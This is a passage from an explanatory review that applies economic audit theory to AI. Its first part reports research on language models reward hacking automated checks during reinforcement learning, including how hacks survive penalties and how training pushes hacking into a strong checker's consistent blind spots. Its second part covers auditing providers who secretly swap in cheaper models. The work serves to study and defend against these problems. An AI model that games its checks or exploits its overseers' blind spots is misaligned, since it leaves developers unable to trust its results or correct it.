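The hack rates understate the difference because a response that solves the problem but also contains an attempt to manipulate the check counts as correct. With random groups, 84% to 95% of all responses in the last ten steps contained such an attempt, compared with less than 0.4% with targeted audits. On new problems, though, the two rules produced about the same number of correct answers, so hacks had mostly replaced failures.

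Correct answers that contain an attempt to hack keep their full reward, which sustains the behaviour and helps to explain why hacking could survive a full audit when a caught hack scored 0.5. Targeting did not help with that score either. When the researchers checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, 46% of responses were hacks at the end, compared with 42% when they checked eight random groups. With a score of −2.5, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes reduced the rate to 0.04%.

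In the other task, Countdown-Code, the model writes a program that reaches a target number by arithmetic. With an audit budget of 28%, a single run that audited random groups ended with 50% hacks, and a single run with targeted audits ended with 0.08%. The targeted run also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems.

Adding up the advantages of the hacks beforehand, as in the example with two groups, would have given a fair guess at the result of most of these comparisons. Li and colleagues calculated this total for 39 runs, using the starting model. Its sign correctly predicted whether hacking would die out or persist in 33 of them. They had committed to their predictions in advance for 16 runs, and 13 of those were right. The size of the total was a poorer guide. A rule designed to make the total even lower did worse in training than the simple targeted rule.

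### Does a larger penalty allow fewer audits?

Becker argued that heavier fines can replace frequent audits. In the LeetCode task, lowering the score of a caught hack from −2.5 to −11.5 raises the penalty from 3 to 12 points. This should reduce the necessary rate of random audits from 50% to 20% (3/15).

Li and colleagues tried this penalty with random audits at 40%, twice the rate the formula requires. When they audited whole groups, over 30% of responses were still hacks at the end of both runs. When they audited single responses, hacking died out in one run, but 13.7% of responses were hacks at the end of the other. Targeted audits worked with a much lighter penalty. In one run with a budget of 33%, a caught hack scored −0.25, which was 0.75 points below a failure, and hacking died out.

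The size of the penalty matters so little because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one hack in a group of 16 is caught and the other 15 responses are honest failures. A heavier penalty moves the hack further from the average, but it increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. The hack's advantage is −3.75 whether it scores −0.25, −2.5 or −1,000. In general, with K responses in a group, no advantage can fall below

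−(K − 1)/√K.

An enormous penalty also pushes up all the other responses in the group by nearly equal amounts, including hacks that the audit missed. In Becker's theory, fines are limited by what offenders can pay, but the limit here comes from how the algorithm compares scores, and a developer can remove it.

With an audit budget of 10% and the usual penalty of −2.5, targeted audits failed, and hacks made up 40% and 45% of responses at the end of two runs. With a penalty of −11.5, hacking fell to 2% about halfway through, then rose to 10% by the end, and reached 45% within ten steps when the researchers continued the training. When they kept the penalty at −2.5 but multiplied the audit's effect on the advantages by 3.1 after the division, only 0.04% of responses were hacks at the end. They ran each of these last two variants once, so the contrast between them is suggestive.

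### Rare, large corrections add noise

A developer can also leave out the division. The expected direction of a training step then depends only on the audit probability multiplied by the correction so, as in Becker's trade-off, halving the audits and doubling the correction gives the same result on average.

In Countdown-Code, a pass scores 1.2 and a failure 0.2, so a caught hack would score −0.8 under a full audit, a correction of 2 points. If the developer audits only a random 28% of passes, the correction has to be 2/0.28, or about 7.1 points, to keep the average score for hacks at −0.8. A caught hack then scores −5.94. The correction for any one hack is either 7.1 points or zero, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. At an audit rate of 1%, the standard deviation would be almost 20 points.

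This method did suppress hacking, to below 1% of responses in all three runs. So did a similar one by Sakib and colleagues, apart from one run that ended at 2.2%. Their method audits random groups and scales up the effect on the advantages after the division. Both had a cost in accuracy on new problems:

| Passes checked | Share checked | Accuracy compared with targeted audits, by run (percentage points) |
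|---|---|---|
| Single responses at random, correction scaled up | 28% | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 |
| Whole groups at random, effect scaled up | 28% | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 |
| All | 100% | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 |

The scaled-up corrections match a full audit on average, and a full audit did about as well as targeted audits. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the randomness of the corrections and the choice of what to audit, not to the corrections' average. In one further run of Sakib and colleagues' method, they checked groups with few passes more often, and most of the loss disappeared. Some of the models trained with random audits also wrote answers that exceeded the length limit, but letting them finish hardly changed the gap.

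The random rule that failed on LeetCode at a 33% audit rate used an unscaled score of −2.5. Random audits can therefore work at low rates if the correction grows as the rate falls and nothing in the algorithm cancels the increase. But in these experiments the model learned its task less well when corrections were rare and large, and a 1% audit rate would presumably have made this much worse.

### Why the weak check cannot replace audits

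It would be convenient if a developer could find hacks by studying the results of the weak check more carefully. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this cannot work in general. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on automatic checks.)

The same model could be trained with the same weak check in two hypothetical worlds, one where every response that passes is correct and one where some are hacks. The check returns the same scores in both worlds, so training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. An alarm based on those records must therefore go off equally often in both.

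No adjustment based on the records alone is guaranteed to be safe either. Suppose some passing responses are correct and others are hacks. The records would look the same if the two sets were swapped, so any adjustment that makes hacks rarer in one case would make correct answers rarer in the other. Outside knowledge of the task can rule out one of the cases. Audits can too, because each one reveals whether the response it examined was correct or a hack.

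Moya and colleagues also explain how hacking can reinforce itself. The weak check rewards a hack as much as a correct answer, so training strengthens whatever the model already produces. In their simplest example, with one correct answer, one hack and one failing response, the more common of the two passing responses grows faster. In more realistic models, the outcome also depends on how much correct answers, hacks and failures have in common, since training on one kind of response affects the others.

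This suggests that audits achieve more if they start early, much as enforcement does before a crime wave. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With a budget of 20%, targeted audits nearly eliminated hacking in two runs from the usual starting point. In a run that started 40 steps later in unaudited training, where hacking had probably spread further, hacking remained at 31% with the same budget. When most responses in a group are hacks, the groups with the fewest passes no longer contain most of the hacks.

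### Audits with limited coverage

Moya and colleagues designed a correction that shifts the model from hacks to correct answers without slowing the rise in its pass rate. Their guarantee requires the audits to cover every hack the model has any chance of producing, throughout training, and the correction to be strong enough to overcome the pressure from the weak check.

Partial audits can still work if the hacks they find are similar enough to the ones they miss that discouraging those found also discourages the rest. Choosing responses at random can achieve this on average, as long as every passing response has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. This guarantee doesn't cover responses that have no chance of being audited, or audits that make systematic mistakes. When the chance of an audit is low, corrections are again large and noisy, and a single training step may not reduce hacking.

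A small experiment supports the case for partial audits. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits according to rules. The weak check looked only at the last two digits, and the model could pass it by copying a misleading hint. Without audits, 99.4% of the model's answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every passing answer was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a random quarter of passing answers were audited.

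The correction has not yet worked on a harder task. Li and colleagues tried it on Countdown-Code, where the original version ruined the model within one step. They then adapted it to their training method, which lost the original guarantees, and hacks rose to 65% of responses in a single run. A version that no longer protected the pass rate ended with hacks at 15%.

### What happens if the strong check has blind spots

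These results all assume that the strong check is right. Li and colleagues treat it as reliable and warn that training would push a model towards any blind spots in the check. Their strong checks were also cheap enough to run on every output, which is how they could measure the hack rates. They did not test strong checks that were expensive or made mistakes, or models with more than four billion parameters. They also did not test whether hacking returns after more than 40 steps of auditing.

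A check that misses faults at random does limited harm. If it catches 75% of the hacks it examines, a hack in a fully audited group receives an average reward of 0.25 × 3.5 − 0.75 × 2.5 = −1, which is still less than the 0.5 for an honest failure.

Consistent blind spots are more dangerous. Suppose 95% of a model's hacks are of a kind that the strong check always catches, and the other 5% are of a kind that it never catches. The detection probability d starts at 95%. Training then eliminates the first kind but keeps rewarding the second as if it were correct work. Eventually only the second kind remains, so d falls to zero and the audits find no hacking. In the economic models, d is a property of the inspector and stays fixed while the inspectee changes its behaviour. Here, training against the check lowers d, and the developer can discover this only by examining some outputs with a different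 check that was not used in training.

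## How can a customer audit a company that runs an AI model on its behalf?

A company that sells a model's answers can save money by running a smaller model than the one its customers pay for, or by running the right model with less precise arithmetic, for example by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third way to cheat customers. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and a company that charges for this text can overstate its length without leaving any trace in the answer.

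A company that runs an AI model for a customer responds to financial incentives, so it fits the classic inspection models closely. The theory of announced audits also applies, because the customer can commit to an audit rate by writing it into the contract or, on a blockchain, into a program that neither side can change.

Checking the answers is an expensive way to detect that the provider has switched models. If the office's reports have a 6% error rate, the clerk needs about 2,170 checks, costing $43,000, to measure that rate to within one percentage point. Those checks could still miss a switch to a smaller model if it raised the rate by less than that margin. Auditing how the provider produced the answers usually costs less.

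### How large a deposit deters cheating on one query

Some systems make the provider pledge a deposit and take part of it whenever an audit exposes cheating. Let g be what the provider saves by cheating on one query, p the audit probability, S the deposit and α the share of the deposit that it forfeits. If audits never miss, cheating on a single query doesn't pay when

p × α × S ≥ g.

The provider has already received its fee and keeps the saving, so it loses only αS if caught. In the earlier formula for the critical audit rate, αS therefore replaces g + F.

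Suppose a query costs the customer one cent and the provider saves a quarter of that, or $0.0025, by using a smaller model. If 1% of queries are audited and a provider caught cheating forfeits 20% of its deposit, the deposit must be at least 0.0025/(0.01 × 0.2) = $1.25 to remove the expected gain from cheating. With that deposit, the provider loses 25 cents each time it is caught, 100 times what it saved on the query.

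### Why the same deposit can fail over time

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that steady cheating can be profitable even if this condition holds at the start of a relationship. Each penalty shrinks the deposit, so the next penalty is smaller, while the saving from cheating stays the same.

In the example, the provider loses 25 cents the first time it is caught cheating, 20 cents the second time and 16 cents the third. If it cheats on 1,000 queries, it saves $2.50 and forfeits $1.08 on average. It can never lose more than its $1.25 deposit, and cheating on 500 queries saves that much.

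Let δ be the chance that the relationship continues after each query. A provider that always cheats expects to save g/(1 − δ) in total and to forfeit pαS/(1 − δ(1 − pα)). For the forfeits to be at least as large as the savings, the deposit must satisfy

S ≥ g/(pα) + g × δ/(1 − δ).

The first term is the deposit from the one-query condition. In the second, δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of later queries, so the deposit must also cover everything the provider could save on those. With 1,000 expected later queries, the minimum deposit is $3.75 instead of $1.25. With 100,000, it is about $251.

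The correction is small in short relationships. In an example from Shang and colleagues with the same audit rate and forfeit, the parties settle accounts once a day and δ is 0.95. The provider then expects 19 more rounds, so the required deposit rises by only 3.8%.

The customer can also solve the problem by taking the whole deposit and expelling the provider after one detected cheat. The one-query condition then requires a deposit of only 25 cents. A cheating provider handles 100 queries on average before an audit catches it, so it saves 25 cents by cheating, then loses the 25-cent deposit and all its future business. But audits of AI output sometimes raise false alarms, and an honest provider would then lose its deposit and future business too. A milder remedy might be to make the provider restore its deposit after each penalty or leave, so that every detected cheat would cost it the full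 25 cents.

Shang and colleagues propose a more elaborate scheme that audits a provider more often after suspicious signs, takes a larger share of the deposit from a provider with a bad record, and holds the deposit for a while after the provider asks to leave. In simulations with deliberately weak penalties, the most profitable steady rate of cheating raised the provider's profit by 6.2%, compared with 13.6% under a simpler scheme. When the basic forfeit was 30% of the deposit, steady cheating gained nothing, and cheating followed by a quick exit lost money. Their proof covers only providers that cheat at a steady rate, and the simulations included only a few less regular strategies, so a cleverer one might still succeed.

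### How to find out which model ran

Running the query again and comparing the answers does not work as an audit if the model picks its words partly at random. Even with the same random numbers, processors may add figures in a different order and round them differently. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, after which the rest of the answer may differ completely.

An auditor can remove this variation or allow for it. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) removes it by fixing the type of processor, the software versions and the random numbers in advance. Anyone who honestly repeats the computation then gets the same answer, byte for byte. Anyone can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers for a light audit, which carries no penalty. A formal challenge goes to a larger committee, which can take the provider's deposit.

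*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that allows for this variation. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the answer can feed all of it through the model in a single pass. Wang and colleagues put the cost of this at about 1% of the cost of writing the answer. The verifier compares some of the model's internal values with those the provider recorded, and accepts differences no larger than those between honest providers' machines.

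Both methods require verifiers who can run the model, and most commercial providers keep theirs secret. Guo and colleagues therefore have the provider prove what it did:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model, which commits it to that model without revealing it.
2. For each query, it records the scores that the running model gave to possible next tokens, and sends the customer a hash of the record.
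3. An auditor sends queries that look like any customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
4. The provider repeats the query with the full-precision model, forces it to choose the same tokens, and proves how far its scores differ from the recorded ones.

Forcing the same choices stops one early difference from changing everything after it. Honest runs of a 70-billion-parameter model differed noticeably from the reference on 0.017% of tokens. The share was 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when a much smaller model replaced the large one.

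In tests on four models, a single audit detected 8-bit arithmetic in 1.3% to 10.3% of cases and a smaller model in 42% to 99%. Guo and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate at under one in 100,000, a figure they extrapolated because their few thousand queries answered honestly produced no false alarms. Shang and colleagues likewise found, in nine pairs of models, that substitutes that saved more computing were generally easier to detect, so a company is generally more likely to be caught making the substitutions that would save it the most.

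### How many queries to audit

Even a very weak test can catch a cheating provider if the auditor repeats it enough times. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of queries and an audit of a cheated query exposes it only 1% of the time. Each random audit then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the cheating. By the usual sample-size formula, the auditor in Guo and colleagues' scheme needs about 3,000 audits to catch the provider with 95% probability. If an audit of a cheated query exposes it 42% of the time, 70 audits are enough.

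These numbers don't depend on how many queries the provider answers, but the affordability of the audits does. The proofs take 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary answers, so 3,000 of them take about as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million answers. That hardly matters to a provider with a billion queries a day. A provider with 100,000 a day would spend far more time on proofs than on its customers. (Keeping the records slows ordinary service by 1% or less.)

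To protect honest providers from false alarms, Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and rejecting a provider only after four alarms in one day. The provider in the example then has about a 35% chance of rejection each day, so it lasts just under three days on average. A penalty larger than its gain from three days of cheating would deter it.

However, this rule favours small-scale cheating. A provider that cheats on 1% of queries causes an average of 0.3 alarms a day, so it would take about ten years to cause four in one day. The auditor can largely fix this by adding up alarms over a month, since this provider would cause about nine and an honest one fewer than one. Guo and colleagues' guarantee covers only providers that cheat on at least 10% of queries.

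### Auditing a training job

Customers also pay providers to fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further on the customer's data. The provider can skip steps, change the settings or invent the records. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) audits this work by repeating small parts of it.

During training, the provider records each step's data, its prediction error (the loss) and the size of the change it made to the model. It also saves the full training state every few steps. It then seals the records with hashes so it can't alter them later. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the records are sealed. For each one, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the training up to that step, and checks that the results match the records exactly.

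In a test with a seven-billion-parameter model and 100 training steps, Xia and colleagues planted a false loss at step 19, a false change size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed. At step 35, the provider had reported a change of zero, but repeating the step gave 0.085, so the auditor rejected the job and stopped. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 exposed the other two violations.

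The audit repeated 34 steps and took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds that training had taken. That is long for a spot check, although fixed overhead such as loading the model takes up a large share of such a short run. Repeating the steps before each target makes the audit more likely to cover a violation. With five violations in 200 steps, ten evenly drawn targets include at least one 23% of the time, while the repeated steps include at least one 55% of the time.

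Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the number of targets needed by drawing most of them from the 15% of steps with the most unusual records. The table compares this method with drawing evenly from all steps, in a 100-step job with a smaller model. Each number of targets in the table gives at least a 90% chance of picking a violation directly.

| Violations | Targets, drawn evenly | Targets, favouring unusual steps | Change in audit time |
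|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps that change the model four times too fast | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| 10 such steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Skipped updates did not stand out in the records, so most of the targeted checks missed them. Xia and colleagues also used their knowledge of the violations to calculate how many targets each method needed, which no customer could do. The provider writes the records itself, so, like a firm that chooses its own tax category, it can make its violations look ordinary. A customer who suspects this would do better to give every record the same chance of being checked.

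Exact repetition also requires slower calculations throughout the training, regardless of the number of audits. For the seven-billion-parameter model, this made each step take 13% to 50% longer. The auditor needs matching hardware and access to the model and the data.

### Paying for the result instead

A customer who can measure the result's quality may not need to know how the contractor produced it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a contractor who secretly chooses both a model and how many tokens to use on a task. The customer pays the contractor a share of the result's value.

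With x tokens, the result is worth M × (1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the most the model can achieve and k is how quickly it gets there. If a token costs w, the contractor keeps spending until the next token would bring in less than w. Let τ = w/(Mk), the smallest share at which any work is worthwhile. The result is then worth M × (1 − τ/s), and the customer keeps

(1 − s) × M × (1 − τ/s).

This is largest when s = √τ. A higher share buys more effort but leaves the customer less of the result.

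The choice of model complicates this. Suppose a cheap model has an M of $10 and a τ of 0.04, and a better one has an M of $16 and a τ of 0.09. Under the formula, the recommended share is 20% for the cheap model and 30% for the better one.

| Share paid | Contractor's profit, cheap model | Contractor's profit, better model | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.96 | $0.61 | $6.40 |
| 30% | $1.79 | $1.63 | $6.07 |
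| 36% | $2.32 | slightly over $2.32 | $7.68 |

If the customer pays 30%, the contractor still prefers the cheap model. The customer has to pay about 36% to make the better model more profitable for the contractor, and the extra value is worth the higher payment.

If measuring the quality costs the customer a fixed amount each time, every figure in the last column falls by that amount, so 36% remains the best share. But if a measurement costs $8, the customer loses 32 cents even at that share and shouldn't sign the contract. If only the cheap model existed, the customer could pay at most M × (1 − √τ)², or $6.40, per measurement without losing money.

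Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to small language models answering mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A program that learned the contractor's role by trial and error usually switched models at a share within 10% to 15% of the predicted one. These questions have known answers, so measuring quality was easy. Sreenivas and Larson also assume that the customer measures every result, and they leave random checks to future work. Saig and colleagues' contracts allow random inspection but don't let the contractor choose its effort separately from the model.

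### Dishonest verifiers and shared deposits

An audit can only deter the provider if enough of the people judging its answers are honest. In Alves and colleagues' system, the provider passes a formal challenge if at least two thirds of the committee report that its answer matches theirs, and otherwise loses its deposit. Slightly more than a third of the committee could therefore make an honest provider lose its deposit, and two thirds could approve a false answer. Alves and colleagues assume that verifiers holding at least two thirds of the deposits are honest.

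Wang and colleagues assume only an honest majority among all verifiers, but a small committee can still have a dishonest one. If 40% of all verifiers are dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority 32% of the time. Either side can therefore appeal once to a new committee. According to their analysis, the possibility of an appeal makes honest voting the only equilibrium. (Verifiers who don't bother to check are a separate problem, which planted faults and attention tests address.)

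Guo and colleagues assume that the auditor is honest, and Xia and colleagues assume that the auditor and provider don't collude. Both assumptions would be doubtful if the provider chose and paid the auditor, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did with theirs.

A provider with 100 customers can cheat them all at once but lose its deposit only once. Some blockchain systems also let one deposit back several services. A deposit large enough to deter cheating on one customer or service may therefore be too small to deter cheating on all of them together. The deposit also may not cover the harm. The 25 cents that a provider forfeits in the example would not compensate an office for a $500 mistake.

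### Honest execution and correct answers

A provider that honestly runs the agreed model still passes on that model's mistakes. If the model gets 6% of reports wrong, even a perfect audit leaves the error rate at 6%. That is above the office's break-even rate of 4%, so the clerk still has to check every report. Similarly, an audit of fine-tuning can show that the provider followed the agreed procedure in the steps the auditor repeated, but not that the finished model works well.

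Auditing the provider is more valuable when the office has stopped checking reports. Suppose the agreed model is wrong 2% of the time, so the office checks nothing and loses an average of $10 a report. If the provider secretly switches to a model that is wrong 6% of the time, the loss rises to $30 a report, and the office has no checks of its own that would reveal the switch.
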